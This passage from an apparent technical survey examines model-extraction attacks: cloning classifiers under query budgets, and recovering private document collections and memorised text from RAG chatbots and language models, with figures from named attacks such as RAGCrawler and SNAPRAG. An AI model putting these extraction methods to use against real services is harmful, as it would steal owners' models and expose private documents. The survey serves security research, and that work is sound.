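Their experiments also show how far a clone can fall short of its target even with nearly ideal probes. The attacker probed with the target's own training images and used the same architecture and training settings. For three networks of increasing depth, the targets were 90.9%, 91.7% and 92.4% accurate on CIFAR-10, and the clones agreed with them on 81.4%, 80.9% and 80.3% of test images. Agreement might be higher with longer training, because the clones made only half as many passes through the data as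 the targets did. The scores may also slightly overestimate agreement on new images, because the researchers recorded each clone's best test score during training.

### Choosing the held-out inputs

Experimenters commonly split one collection of inputs into probes and a held-out test set. Zhang and colleagues did much the same, probing with CIFAR-10's training images and testing on its test images. Such a test measures how well the clone does on inputs similar to the probes, but users may send different kinds of inputs.

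Held-out inputs can repeat inputs that the attacker has already probed. If an experimenter collects 20,000 random requests to the Zipf table and uses half as probes, about 82% of the other half are for entries that the attacker has already probed. The clone scores 83% on that second half but only 10% after the experimenter removes the repeats.

According to Sterkenburg and Grünwald, Wolpert considers the score without repeats a more natural measure of generalisation, while most learning theory uses the score with repeats. They don't think removing repeats is clearly better when answers are noisy, because a learner still has something to estimate about inputs it has seen. The score with repeats is the relevant one for an attacker whose customers will keep asking for the same popular entries.

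The choice of test inputs changes the clone's score more than most improvements to the clone would. After 10,000 probes of the Zipf table, with ten possible answers, the expected scores are as follows.

| Test inputs | Share already covered | Clone's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 82% | 83% |
| All entries equally | 28% | 35% |
| The less popular half of the entries, equally | 13% | 22% |
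| Only entries that no probe has hit | 0% | 10% |

Each kind of test has a weakness when the target is a trained model. Ordinary inputs contain few rare cases, and pictures drawn uniformly from all possible pictures are nearly all meaningless noise. Jagielski and colleagues' clones of a clothing classifier did much worse on random-pixel images than on ordinary test pictures, but neither score shows how they would do on photographs of unusual clothes. Testing that requires a collection of such photographs, so the experimenter has to know in advance which kinds of clothes are rare.

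An ordinary test can easily miss complete failure on a rare group. Suppose 0.5% of requests concern one topic, on which the clone is always wrong. A test with 1,000 ordinary requests includes about five on that topic, which lower the score by half a percentage point. For a clone that is about 90% accurate, chance typically moves the score by about one point between such tests, so nobody would notice the drop. A test with 200 requests, all on that topic, would make the failure obvious.

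Testing a clone separately on common requests and on a rare topic also lets the experimenter calculate its accuracy for any mix of the two. If the clone scores 90% on common requests and 0% on the rare topic, its overall accuracy is 89.6% when the topic makes up 0.5% of requests and 45% when it makes up half.

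## How the choice of probes changes what a budget buys

Suppose a lender's model approves every applicant whose credit score reaches a hidden threshold between 0 and 1,000. An attacker who wants to know the threshold to within one point could probe every whole-number score, which takes about 1,000 probes. Bisecting the range takes far fewer. The attacker first tries a score of 500. If the model approves it, the threshold is 500 or lower, and the attacker tries 250 next. If the model rejects it, the attacker tries 750. Each answer halves the remaining range, so after ten probes it is less than one point wide.

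By the counting bound, no method can reliably distinguish 1,000 possible thresholds with fewer than ten yes-or-no answers. The advantage of bisection over evenly spaced probes grows with the precision the attacker wants. Finding the threshold to within a tenth of a point takes 14 probes with bisection and about 10,000 with even spacing.

Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, treat extraction as active learning, in which a learner chooses the inputs whose labels it asks for. In one form, the learner can only choose among inputs drawn from the real distribution, while in another, called query synthesis, it can make up any input. Chandrasekaran and colleagues argue that query synthesis describes an attacker better, since an attacker can send any input.

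For a linear classifier with d features, the number of random samples needed for an error rate of ε grows roughly as d/ε. An adaptive learner needs only about d × log(1/ε) queries, under certain assumptions about the inputs. Using only labels, Chandrasekaran and colleagues copied most of the linear classifiers they attacked for $0.09 in Amazon queries, or about 900 queries at the price they list.

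### A small region has to be found first

Now suppose the lender's model gives an unusual answer only to scores inside a hidden band one point wide. Bisecting can't find the band, just as it can't find the door controller's code, and the attacker may need about 1,000 evenly spaced probes to hit it.

After a hit, bisecting works again. Each edge of the band is within one point of the successful probe, so ten more probes per edge locate it to within a thousandth of a point. The whole search takes about 1,020 probes, compared with a million evenly spaced ones for the same precision. In general, if the band takes up a fraction w of the line and the attacker wants to locate its edges to within a fraction ε, the search takes about

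1/w + 2 × log₂(w/ε)

probes. Adaptive probing reduces only the second term. If the band is no wider than the error the attacker will accept, the second term disappears and the first is 1/ε, the same as for evenly spaced probes. Sanjoy Dasgupta's lower bounds for active learning rest on the same difficulty.

The linear classifiers in Chandrasekaran and colleagues' definition avoid this problem because their boundaries pass through the centre of the input space. If the inputs are spread evenly around the centre, each label covers half of them, and the attacker finds examples of both almost immediately. If a boundary cut off only a small corner, the attacker would again need many queries to find an input inside it.

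An attacker who already has one example from inside the band can skip the first 1,000 probes, so starting data is useful even when it contains no answers from the target.

### Where the probes come from

Attackers can draw on four kinds of input, and often combine them.

| Source of probes | What it covers well | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs like the target's own | Ordinary traffic, roughly in proportion | Rare cases, and behaviour on unusual inputs |
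| Public data from elsewhere | Patterns that the two collections share | Classes and topics that the public data lacks |
| Synthetic inputs | Whatever the generating program can produce | Realistic inputs that it never produces |
| Inputs near the current decision boundary | The exact position of known boundaries | Regions that no earlier probe has hit |

The simplest synthetic probes are random pixels or letters, and nearly all of them are wasted. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) estimates that a random image has about a one in ten million chance of falling within the training distribution of its target, a CIFAR-10 classifier. For a language task, the estimate is one in 10,000.

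Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2020), in *MAZE*, found that probing with noise produced a CIFAR-10 clone with only about a tenth of the target's accuracy, roughly what guessing would achieve. They instead trained a program to generate images on which the clone and the target disagreed. They couldn't see inside the target, so they estimated how to improve each image by altering it slightly and querying the target to see how its answers changed. Their clones reached 91% to 99% of the target's accuracy on four image collections, but attacks of this kind on CIFAR-10 used as many as 30 million queries, or 600 for each of its 50,000 training images.

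Kariyappa and colleagues needed between 2 and 24 times fewer queries when they had 100 of the target's training images than when they had none. Public data helped only if it resembled the target's training data. When a clothing classifier was queried with pictures of handwritten digits, the clone reached 41% of the target's accuracy, while a suitable public collection could bring a clone to as much as 97%.

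### Prior data against the target's answers

A successful clone's accuracy may come partly from what the attacker had before probing. Shafran and colleagues tried to measure this. Their baseline attacker holds a random share of the target's training inputs, sends only those to the target, and trains a clone on the answers. Other attackers start with the same share and add public or synthetic probes until the total equals the size of the target's training set.

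The baseline attacker did well with a modest share of the data on both CIFAR-10 and MNLI, a task about how pairs of sentences relate.

| Share of training inputs held | Clone's accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Clone's accuracy, MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79.2% | 77.9% |
| 50% | 92.1% | 81.9% |
| Target's own accuracy | 95.5% | 83.6% |

On CIFAR-10, adding other probes improved performance by up to 50% for an attacker who held 1% of the training inputs, but by at most 1.4% for one who held half. (The 20-million-query synthetic attack was an exception to the common budget, and the researchers tested it with up to 30% of the training inputs.)

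Shafran and colleagues also varied the answers used to train the clones. One clone learned from the target's full probabilities, another from its labels alone, and a third from the true labels, without using the target. The three reached nearly the same accuracy and learned at a similar speed. Full probabilities helped somewhat when the attacker had little prior data and used probes very unlike the target's training data. Shafran and colleagues conclude that otherwise the target mainly served to label the attacker's data, and that other ways of getting labels may be cheaper.

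This conclusion applies to attackers who want a model that is good at the task. The baseline probes came from the target's own training data, where its answers probably matched the true labels almost every time, so the experiment had little chance of showing a difference. An attacker who wants high fidelity also needs to copy the target's mistakes, which the true labels don't contain.

In another experiment, the researchers made the target return plausible but misleading answers to inputs on which it had low confidence. Attackers who relied on the extra probes then did only about as well as the baseline attacker, or worse. The defense worked less well against some MNLI attacks, whose probes resembled the real task. Public and synthetic probes therefore help only if the target's answers to them reveal something about its answers to ordinary inputs. For example, the delivery firm's prices for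 light parcels revealed its prices for heavy ones because the same rule covered both.

The cost of an attack also depends on the choice of probes. Shafran and colleagues estimate that labelling CIFAR-10's 60,000 images through Amazon would cost $2,400. An attack that uses 20 million queries is cheaper than this only if each query costs less than $0.00012. An attacker who needs only 3,000 well-chosen images could pay up to $0.80 per query. Labels for medical images are likely to be much more expensive, so an attacker could pay more per query.

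### Budget curves for image classifiers

*Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) compares three sources of probes at the same budgets. The attacker sees only labels and tests each clone on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. The related images come from CINIC-10, a collection similar to CIFAR-10, and the synthetic ones come from Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The table gives each clone's fidelity to a target that is 93.6% accurate. All probes were selected at random, and all clones are of the same type.

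| Queries | Target's training images | Related images | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 82.5% | 71.5% | 66.3% |
| 5,000 | 88.5% | 82.2% | 69.5% |
| 10,000 | 91.0% | 84.7% | 73.4% |
| 20,000 | 92.4% | 87.5% | 76.2% |
| 45,000 | 93.4% | 89.6% | 77.3% |

A thousand real training images produced a better clone than 45,000 synthetic images, and one about as faithful as the one from 5,000 related images. The last 25,000 probes added only one or two points, whatever their source.

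These curves also depend on what the clone learned before the attack. The network in the table was pretrained on ImageNet. A smaller network that started from scratch reached 51.0% with 1,000 genuine images and 91.4% with 45,000. The gap between the two networks shrank from 31 points to two as the budget grew, though they also differ in design, so pretraining may not explain the whole gap. The synthetic images also draw on prior knowledge, because Stable Diffusion was trained on real pictures. An attacker who uses it has no images from the target but knows far more than one who starts with random noise.

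Even the best clones failed to reproduce most of the target's mistakes. When Oliynyk and colleagues used 45,000 genuine images and gave the clone the same architecture as the target, it reproduced 98.4% of the target's correct answers but only 21.1% of its wrong ones. They conclude that a target's accuracy limits the fidelity of its clones. More accurate targets were generally easier to copy, but the limit isn't strict, since one clone agreed with a 91.8%-accurate target on 92.0% of test images.

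Choosing probes adaptively sometimes saved many queries. With active learning, 10,000 synthetic images gave 78.6% fidelity, more than the full set of 45,000 gave without it. Results at smaller budgets were mixed, and against another target active learning lowered fidelity by 1.8 points at 1,000 queries. Oliynyk and colleagues suggest that a clone trained on so few answers can't yet be used to pick out useful probes.

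At 10,000 queries, altering images to move them across the clone's current decision boundary raised fidelity by 2.8 points against one target and lowered it by 3.8 against another. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because one clone that used randomly selected images lost three points as its budget rose from 5,000 to 20,000 queries.

Larger query budgets still gave higher accuracy. Two earlier attacks that used synthetic images and saw only labels reached 84.5% and 87.9% with eight million queries, compared with 78.5% for Oliynyk and colleagues with 45,000. The earlier attacks were therefore six to nine percentage points more accurate, but used nearly 180 times as many queries.

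The source of the probes also affects how well attackers can judge their own success. After 1,000 synthetic probes, a clone agreed with the target on 91% of held-out synthetic images but only 66% of real test images, so the held-out images overestimated its success. Held-out images led to an underestimate when attackers used related images as probes. With 45,000 probes, their clone scored 78% on held-out related images and 90% on the real test.

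### Graphs and the wrong assumption

Graph neural networks classify each item by combining its features with those of linked items, such as products that customers often buy together. In *GraphIP-Bench*, Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested 12 attacks on ten graphs, with budgets from 5% to 100% of a standard maximum. At medium budgets, the strongest attacks exceeded 90% fidelity on most of the graphs.

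Larger budgets brought diminishing returns here too. On a graph of computer products, one simple attack reached 51% fidelity with 5% of the maximum budget, 67% with 10% and 81% with all of it. Zhao and colleagues say in one place that fidelity levels off at about half the maximum budget, and in another that it levels off by a quarter.

More elaborate ways of choosing probes didn't always help. CEGA, an attack that prioritises well-connected and uncertain items, was the most efficient on graphs where linked items usually belong to the same class. But on the computer-products graph, it averaged only 54% at the full budget, with a standard deviation of 33 points across three runs. Zhao and colleagues say the graph's many links, about 37 per item, disrupted CEGA's choices. Another adaptive attack, AdvMEA, fell from 36% at the smallest budget to 23% at the largest, although its results varied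 widely between runs.

On a graph where linked items often belong to different classes, AdvMEA reached only 22% fidelity, compared with 77% for the strongest attacks. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to its probe generator, which relies on the assumption that neighbours share a class. If such an assumption is wrong, the attacker can use up a large query budget on probes that reveal little.

Synthetic probes did better on graphs than on images. On the three largest or least uniform graphs, attacks without real data typically came within five points of the best attacks that had it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that synthetic probes work when they cover the target's classes well.

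### Starting examples and tabular models

*CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks on models of tabular data, most of them with a budget of 1,000 queries. It begins with an earlier attack, Autolycus, which starts from a few examples of each class (the seed set) and makes each new probe by slightly changing one it has already sent. The paper says that Autolycus's "coverage is a property of the seed set, not the budget". A region far from all the starting examples may get no probes.

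To test how much the starting examples matter, Magara and colleagues removed some classes from them while keeping the budget fixed. When the attacker had examples of 11 of the 17 classes in one data set and 7 of the 10 in another, average fidelity fell by 9.3 points. With only 6 and 4 classes, respectively, it fell by 20.2 points. This supports the claim that starting examples matter, but the researchers didn't measure coverage directly or test whether a much larger budget could make up the loss.

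Autolycus also uses explanations that the target returns with its answers. One explanation tool, LIME, divides each numerical feature into ranges, and the attack uses the limits of those ranges to choose values for new probes. This raised fidelity by up to 41 points. But LIME's default limits are quartiles of a background data set and contain no information about the target model. Attackers who instead calculated quartiles from their own data did just as well on average. For two types of model, one example per class was enough to get nearly the whole gain.

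Magara and colleagues' own attack, Cutpurse, uses no explanations and adds two kinds of probe:

- Diverse probes combine or alter the values of existing examples. From the candidates, the attack picks those farthest from the examples it already has, while staying reasonably close to the starting data.
- Boundary probes bisect between two examples with different labels, in eight steps.

Across 30 combinations of data set and model type, Cutpurse averaged 80.1% fidelity, compared with 76.3% for Autolycus. Using the two kinds of probe together raised fidelity by 5.9 points on data with continuous features but lowered it by 1.7 points on purely categorical data, where two values have no meaningful midpoint.

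The best use of the budget also depended on the target. In a separate comparison, naive Bayes models, which estimate how often each value occurs in each class, gained 6.4 points from diverse probes. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, gained 4.7 points from boundary search and its accompanying steps. With only 100 queries, Cutpurse could do worse than Autolycus because it used up to 55 of them on these two kinds of probe. With 250 queries, it did better than Autolycus in the examples Magara and colleagues report.

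### When answers are noisy

If a target's answers vary at random, the attacker may need to repeat probes, which leaves less of the budget for new ones. Bisection is especially vulnerable to this because one wrong answer discards the half of the range that contains the threshold. If each answer has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, all the answers in a ten-probe search are right only 35% of the time. Sending each probe five times and keeping the majority answer raises this to 92%, but the search then takes 50 probes.

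An attacker needs many more repeat queries on inputs where the target answers inconsistently. If the target gives the more common of two labels only 60% of the time, the majority of five answers has a 68% chance of being that label. Raising the chance to 95% takes about 65 answers. Many adaptive attacks send their probes near a decision boundary, where the target's answers are often least consistent.

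Randomising the answers raised the cost of Chandrasekaran and colleagues' attack on linear classifiers 40-fold, from $0.09 to $3.65, which is still very little. A defence that chose which answers to change based on the input worked better against adaptive attacks, but an attacker could get around it with ordinary learning methods that don't choose probes adaptively.

Moshruba and Parsa (2026), in *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?*, measured how much an attacker loses by repeating probes on a target that is naturally random. Spiking neural networks process information as brief pulses. The ones in this study turn each pixel's brightness into random pulses, so the same picture can get different labels on different tries.

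This randomness limits fidelity on single answers, because no clone can match the target's answer more often than the target gives its most common label. For a classifier of handwritten digits, the limit was 99.7% on test pictures but 63.6% on random pixels. A clone that agreed with this target on 60% of random-pixel images would be close to the maximum, although 60% would be a poor score against a target that always gives the same answer to the same image.

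In Moshruba and Parsa's experiment, the attacker had 102,400 queries and started with 100 real pictures of digits. It made new probes by shifting each picture in the direction that most increased the clone's error. Moshruba and Parsa compared sending each picture once with sending it five times and keeping the most common label. They also altered pictures to make the clone give a chosen wrong label, and measured how often the target gave that label too.

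| Target and method | Distinct pictures probed | Agreement on test digits | Altered pictures that also fooled the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, one query each | 102,400 | 96.1% | 11.4% |
| Spiking network, one query each | 102,400 | 90.3% | 1.9% |
| Spiking network, five queries each | 20,480 | 90.2% | 12.0% |

Repeating the probes cut the number of distinct pictures to a fifth but didn't noticeably change how often the clone agreed with the hidden system on ordinary digits. The repetition also made the clone much more useful for planning further attacks, which depend on knowing accurately where the boundaries between classes are.

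With one query per picture, a larger budget sometimes made the clone agree less with its target. In a separate set of runs, average agreement on test digits peaked at 89.6% after 12,800 queries and later fell to 85.9%. Agreement declined in two of the three runs. Moshruba and Parsa think that wrong labels accumulated as the probes moved further from real digits. The clone trained on majority answers didn't decline this way, but it still agreed with the spiking target less often than the ordinary network's clone agreed with its own target. Randomness in the answers to test digits can't explain that gap, since it would still allow 99.7% agreement, and the researchers don't know what causes it.

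## Recovering hidden documents and memorised text

Many chatbots answer from a private collection of documents, such as a company's support notes. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program called the retriever finds the k documents closest to the user's question, and a language model writes an answer from them. To compare texts, the retriever uses an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers called a vector. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions.

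The retriever selects which documents each probe reaches, so an attacker who wants to copy the collection can't request them one by one. A document that never ranks in the top k for any probe stays hidden, even if the chatbot faithfully reproduces every document it retrieves.

Some documents are much harder to reach than others. Suppose five documents have vectors pointing at 0°, 2°, 4°, 120° and 240° on a circle, and k is 1. The document at 240° is retrieved for a third of all possible question directions. The document at 2° is retrieved only for questions between 1° and 3°, or one direction in 180, because one of its neighbours is closer to every other direction. If k is 3, the same document is retrieved for two-thirds of all directions. Real vectors have hundreds of dimensions, but many close neighbours can keep a document out of the results in much the same way.

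### The N/k floor

Each probe reaches at most k documents, so B probes reach at most B × k. Reaching all N documents therefore takes at least N/k probes. With 1,000 documents and k = 10, an attacker needs at least 100 probes to reach every document and at least 70 to reach 70% of the documents.

An attacker can match this floor only if no document comes up twice. If each probe returned ten random documents, it would miss any given document with probability 0.99. Since 0.99^120 is about 0.30, about 120 probes would reach 70% of the collection. After 1,000 probes, the attacker would probably have reached every document.

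### The greedy guarantee

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Connect the Dots*, present an attack called RAGCrawler, which tries to reach as many different documents as possible. If D(q) is the set of documents that probe q retrieves, the attacker wants B probes that maximise

coverage = |D(q₁) ∪ D(q₂) ∪ … ∪ D(q_B)| / N.

Recovering hidden documents is a case of entry coverage, with documents as the entries. A greedy attacker sends the probe expected to return the most new documents, given the results so far. Yao and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, this strategy achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the expected coverage of the best possible strategy with the same budget.

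The reason is easiest to see when the attacker knows exactly what each probe would retrieve. Suppose the best B probes would reach M documents in total, and the greedy attacker has reached m so far. The best B probes would reach at least M − m documents the attacker still lacks, so at least one of those probes would add (M − m)/B or more. The greedy attacker's next probe adds at least as many, so each probe closes at least 1/B of the remaining gap between m and M. After B probes, the gap is at most (1 − 1/B)^B × M, which is always less than M/e, or about 37% of M.

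A greedy attacker can recover fewer documents than the best set of probes would. In a collection of four documents with k = 2, suppose the available probes retrieve documents 1 and 2, documents 3 and 4, or documents 2 and 3. Each probe retrieves two new documents at first, so the attacker may start with any of them. If it starts with documents 2 and 3, a second probe can add only one more. The attacker then has three documents, while the other two probes together would have retrieved all four. Its total is 75% of the best possible, which is exactly the guaranteed minimum for B = 2.

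When retrieval is partly random, the argument uses expected values and needs two conditions. Another probe must never reduce coverage, and a probe's expected gain must never rise as the attacker learns more. To prove the second condition, Yao and colleagues assume that the service handles each question independently, so earlier results don't change the probabilities of what an unsent question would retrieve.

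That assumption suits an attacker who already knows the collection and is unsure only about randomness in the retriever. A real attacker doesn't know what the collection contains and gets clues from earlier answers. Suppose the attacker thinks there is a 10% chance that the collection includes French manuals. A question in French would reveal ten new documents if it does and none if it doesn't, so the expected gain is one document. If an answer then mentions a French manual, the expected gain rises to nearly ten, which breaks the second condition.

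The greedy attacker must also calculate the expected gain of every possible question. RAGCrawler can't, because it never sees which documents the service retrieved and can't examine every sentence someone might type. Instead, it estimates the gain by turning each answer into a graph of things and their relations, then looking for gaps. For example, if the graph lists fixes for two software faults but none for a third, RAGCrawler may ask about the third. The 63% guarantee doesn't cover these estimates, so the evidence for RAGCrawler comes from experiments.

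### Coverage after 1,000 probes

Yao and colleagues tested RAGCrawler on samples of 1,000 documents from four collections: coronavirus research (TREC-COVID), scientific papers (SciDocs), health information (NFCorpus) and conversations between patients and doctors (Healthcare). They paired each collection with four language models and set k to 10. The attacker knew the collection's general topic.

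With 1,000 probes and the BGE retriever, RAGCrawler retrieved 66.8% of the documents on average. Two earlier attacks, IKEA and RAGThief, retrieved 46.1% and 9.6%. IKEA builds its questions around keywords, while RAGThief asks for continuations of text it has already obtained. Refusals counted as retrieving nothing, which partly explains RAGThief's low score. With one of the four language models, it retrieved no documents.

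A thousand probes with k = 10 can retrieve up to 10,000 documents, counting repeats, so RAGCrawler's average of 668 different documents is far below what random draws from the collection would have produced. The table gives its results with one language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and includes a second retriever, GTE.

| Collection | Coverage after 1,000 probes, BGE | Probes to reach 70%, BGE | Coverage after 1,000 probes, GTE |
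|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-COVID | 49.4% | 4,040 | 76.5% |
| SciDocs | 66.1% | 1,163 | 83.3% |
| NFCorpus | 79.7% | 595 | 73.8% |
| Healthcare | 80.7% | 568 | 72.8% |

Reaching 70% coverage took between 8 and 58 times the minimum of 70 probes. Changing the retriever raised average coverage from 69.0% to 76.6% but lowered coverage on two of the four collections, so a retriever that limits how much an attacker recovers from one collection may let the attacker recover more from another.

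RAGCrawler's advantage over IKEA was small at first and grew with the budget. On Healthcare, both attacks reached half of the documents with about 210 probes, but reaching 70% took RAGCrawler 568 probes and IKEA 1,231. On the other three collections, IKEA did not reach 70% within 5,000 probes. Its coverage of TREC-COVID rose only from 16.1% to 19.6% between 1,000 and 5,000 probes.

RAGCrawler slowed down too. It took 595 probes to reach 70% of NFCorpus and another 1,158 to reach 90%. On TREC-COVID, it had reached only 72.5% after 5,000 probes.

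Increasing k helps each probe recover more new documents, but with diminishing returns. On TREC-COVID, 1,000 probes covered about 28% of the documents when k was 5, 49% when it was 10, and more than 60% when it was 20. Doubling k halves the minimum number of probes needed, but coverage less than doubles because earlier probes have already retrieved many of the extra documents.

Being told the topic helped RAGCrawler only a little. When it wasn't told, the attack used one probe to infer the topic, and its coverage changed by between −7 and +3 percentage points. IKEA's coverage changed more without the topic, falling from 51.3% to 10.8% on SciDocs but rising from 16.1% to 39.1% on TREC-COVID.

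Yao and colleagues quote a price of $20 per 1,000 requests for Google's Vertex AI Search. At that price, the probes needed to reach 70% would have cost between $11 and $81. The full TREC-COVID collection has about 171,300 documents, so reaching all of them with k = 10 would take at least 17,130 probes, which would cost $343. The actual number of probes would probably be much higher, partly because a full collection contains more closely related documents than a sample of 1,000.

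### Retrieving a document and recovering its content

Coverage counts the documents that the service retrieved while answering, and researchers can check this count in the service's internal records. The attacker sees only the answer, which may use one sentence from one of ten retrieved documents, so an attack with high coverage may still obtain little text.

Yao and colleagues tested how useful the stolen material was by building substitute chatbots with it and asking each one roughly 2,000 questions per collection. On SciDocs, coverage did not predict the results well.

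| Attack | SciDocs documents retrieved | Test questions the substitute answered |
|---|---|---|
| RAGThief | 5.3% | 4.9% |
| IKEA | 51.3% | 1.8% |
| RAGCrawler | 66.1% | 38.1% |

A question counted as answered if the substitute didn't refuse, even if its answer was wrong. Yao and colleagues think that IKEA's material came from too small a region of the collection. That can't be the whole explanation, since IKEA had retrieved more than half of the documents. Its answers may have left out details needed for the test questions. On NFCorpus, where IKEA's coverage was almost the same, its substitute answered 42.2% of the questions.

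Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues (2026), in *SNAPRAG*, measured retrieval and recovered text separately. They counted a document as recovered if the attacker had a passage with a ROUGE-L score above 0.5. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, even if other words come between them. For example, if a document reads "the pump needs a new seal", the copy "the pump needs a seal" scores 0.91. The paraphrase "replace the seal of the pump" scores only 0.33, although it conveys much the same information.

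The researchers compared four attacks, giving each 1,000 probes. RAGCrawler sends the chatbot ordinary questions, while the other three send requests to reproduce the documents it has retrieved.

| Attack | TREC-COVID, retrieved | TREC-COVID, text recovered | SciDocs, retrieved | SciDocs, text recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGCrawler | 73.4% | 0.2% | 84.1% | 0.5% |
| PirateRAG | 57.8% | 51.9% | 45.4% | 41.7% |
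| RAGThief | 86.2% | 84.0% | 78.7% | 77.0% |
| SNAPRAG | 92.6% | 92.1% | 97.3% | 96.9% |

RAGCrawler retrieved most of both collections but recovered almost none of their wording. Coşğun and colleagues point out that it aims to collect facts, so this doesn't make it a failure. Those facts may be all an attacker needs to run a rival support service, but republishing a licensed handbook requires the text.

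The two teams' figures for the same attack differ widely. RAGThief covered 13.1% of TREC-COVID documents in Yao and colleagues' experiment and 86.2% in Coşğun and colleagues', although both target systems used 1,000 documents, k = 10, the same language model and a BGE retriever. RAGCrawler covered 49.4% in the first experiment and 73.4% in the second. The attackers' use of different language models to write questions probably explains little of the gap, because RAGThief reached only 27.1% when Yao and colleagues tried a model from the same family as Coşğun and colleagues'. Differences in how each team implemented the attacks may matter more, so a ranking within one experiment is more reliable than a comparison between the two.

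### Separate scores for the retriever and the language model

In *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026) compared six attacks under the same conditions. Their retrieval score is the number of different documents retrieved divided by the total number retrieved, including repeats. Another score measures how closely the answers reproduce the retrieved text.

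The retrieval score measures how little an attack repeats itself, so it can't be compared directly with coverage. An attack that stops after one probe scores 100%, the same as one that matches the N/k floor. RAGCrawler recovered 668 documents, two-thirds of the collection, from up to 10,000 retrievals, yet it would score only about 7% by the same formula.

Results on a collection of Vietnamese medical questions and answers show that an attack can do well on one score and badly on the other. One method sends random word fragments, another, DGEA, looks for queries unlike the documents it has already extracted, and a third, IKEA, asks natural questions.

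| Attack | Retrieval score | Wording reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Random word fragments | 7.5% | 100% |
| DGEA | 39.5% | 99.0% |
| IKEA | 24.2% | 2.0% |

The random fragments kept retrieving the same documents, which the chatbot copied perfectly. IKEA retrieved a wider range of documents but obtained almost none of their wording.

On four English-language collections, an attack that did not use the chatbot's answers had an average retrieval score of 56.9%, compared with 60.9% for DGEA, 24.5% for IKEA and 26.5% for CopyBreak, all of which are adaptive attacks. It chose random points from the range of vectors that ordinary Wikipedia sentences produce, and wrote queries to match them. When Qi and colleagues also made each attack's queries differ from its own earlier ones, the Wikipedia-based attack's score rose to 71.8% and DGEA's to 67.2%. Spreading probes widely may therefore matter more than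 following up on answers.

DGEA did well only when the attacker and the retriever used the same embedding model, an advantage that an outsider may lack. IKEA and CopyBreak used natural sentences and did about equally well with different models.

A service can also retrieve only documents that are similar enough to the question. A probe then reaches fewer than k documents, and sometimes none. Qi and colleagues found that a strict similarity threshold cut nearly every attack's retrieval score almost to zero, but also made the retriever miss documents that ordinary users needed. At a lower threshold, DGEA's average score fell from 60.9% to 24.0%, while IKEA's rose from 24.5% to 31.3%. IKEA's higher score doesn't necessarily mean it found more documents, because the threshold also reduces the score's denominator.

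How the owner stores the collection also affects the attacker's progress. Many services split long documents into overlapping chunks and retrieve those instead of whole documents. Qi and colleagues found that attackers then obtained less private information per word retrieved, partly because the overlaps repeated text. Chunking also raises the minimum number of probes needed to reach the whole collection. If 1,000 documents become 5,000 chunks and k stays at 10, that minimum rises from 100 to 500.

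### Probes, money and time

SNAPRAG makes each new query by changing words in text it has already recovered, so that the query differs from earlier ones. It doesn't need a language model to write queries. Coşğun and colleagues measured how many probes it took to recover the text of half the documents in five collections of 1,000 documents each.

| Collection | k | Floor for half the documents | Probes SNAPRAG needed |
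|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-BioASQ | 3 | 167 | 997 |
| Mini-Wikipedia | 5 | 100 | 942 |
| Neural Bridge | 5 | 100 | 453 |
| TREC-COVID | 10 | 50 | 219 |
| SciDocs | 10 | 50 | 208 |

SNAPRAG needed four to nine times the floor. PirateRAG needed up to 1,671 probes. RAGThief either needed more probes than SNAPRAG or stopped before recovering half.

An attack that used fewer probes didn't always cost less. Coşğun and colleagues estimated what a commercial service would charge for the tokens used in their experiments. At $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, recovering half of SciDocs would cost $6.69 with SNAPRAG and $11.36 with RAGThief. On TREC-COVID, SNAPRAG used 209 probes and would cost $8.43, while RAGThief used 260 and would cost $7.57, because SNAPRAG's probes produced longer answers. RAGThief's cost would more than double if the attacker also paid the same prices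 for the language model that writes its queries.

SNAPRAG also spends a lot of time preparing queries. For SciDocs, it used 214 probes at an average of 377 seconds each, or about 22 hours. RAGThief used 466 probes but finished in about nine hours. SNAPRAG had prepared 2,426 queries, so part of the time it spent would be useful only if the attack continued.

Blocked probes also use up the budget. In another experiment, a separate model blocked requests and answers it considered unsafe, which mainly had the effect of cutting the budget. On Mini-Wikipedia, it blocked 41% of SNAPRAG's 2,000 probes, leaving 1,184. The share of documents recovered fell from 68.5% to 50.7%, almost exactly what 1,000 probes recovered without blocking. On SciDocs, it blocked only 1.2% of probes and made little difference.

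### Text memorised during training

A language model can also reproduce text that it memorised during training. No retriever is involved, so the N/k floor does not apply. The model's output is partly random, so the same prompt can produce a memorised passage on one attempt and something else on the next.

Nasr and colleagues (2023) extracted memorised passages from language models and used them to estimate how many remained unseen. That number is as hard to estimate as the number of unseen entries in a table. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of producing each of 100 common passages and a 0.001% chance of producing each of 10,000 rare ones. The expected number found after n attempts is again the sum of 1 − (1 − q)^n over all passages, where q is a passage's probability per attempt.

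| Attempts | Common passages found | Rare passages found | Total, out of 10,100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63 | 100 | 163 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 952 | 1,052 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 6,321 | 6,421 |

After 1,000 attempts, an attacker has found less than 2% of the passages, and the Good–Turing estimate can't show how many remain.

Hayes and colleagues apply the same formula to individual passages. They call a passage (n, p)-discoverable if n attempts with a given prompt have at least probability p of producing it. For a passage with probability q per attempt, this means

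1 − (1 − q)^n ≥ p, or n ≥ ln(1 − p)/ln(1 − q).

Suppose the prompt is the beginning of a memorised passage and the next 50 tokens are missing. The model must generate all 50 correctly, so q is the product of their probabilities. If every token has the same probability, the number of attempts needed is as follows.

| Probability of each correct token | Probability of all 50 (q) | Attempts for p = 50% | Attempts for p = 95% |
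|---|---|---|---|
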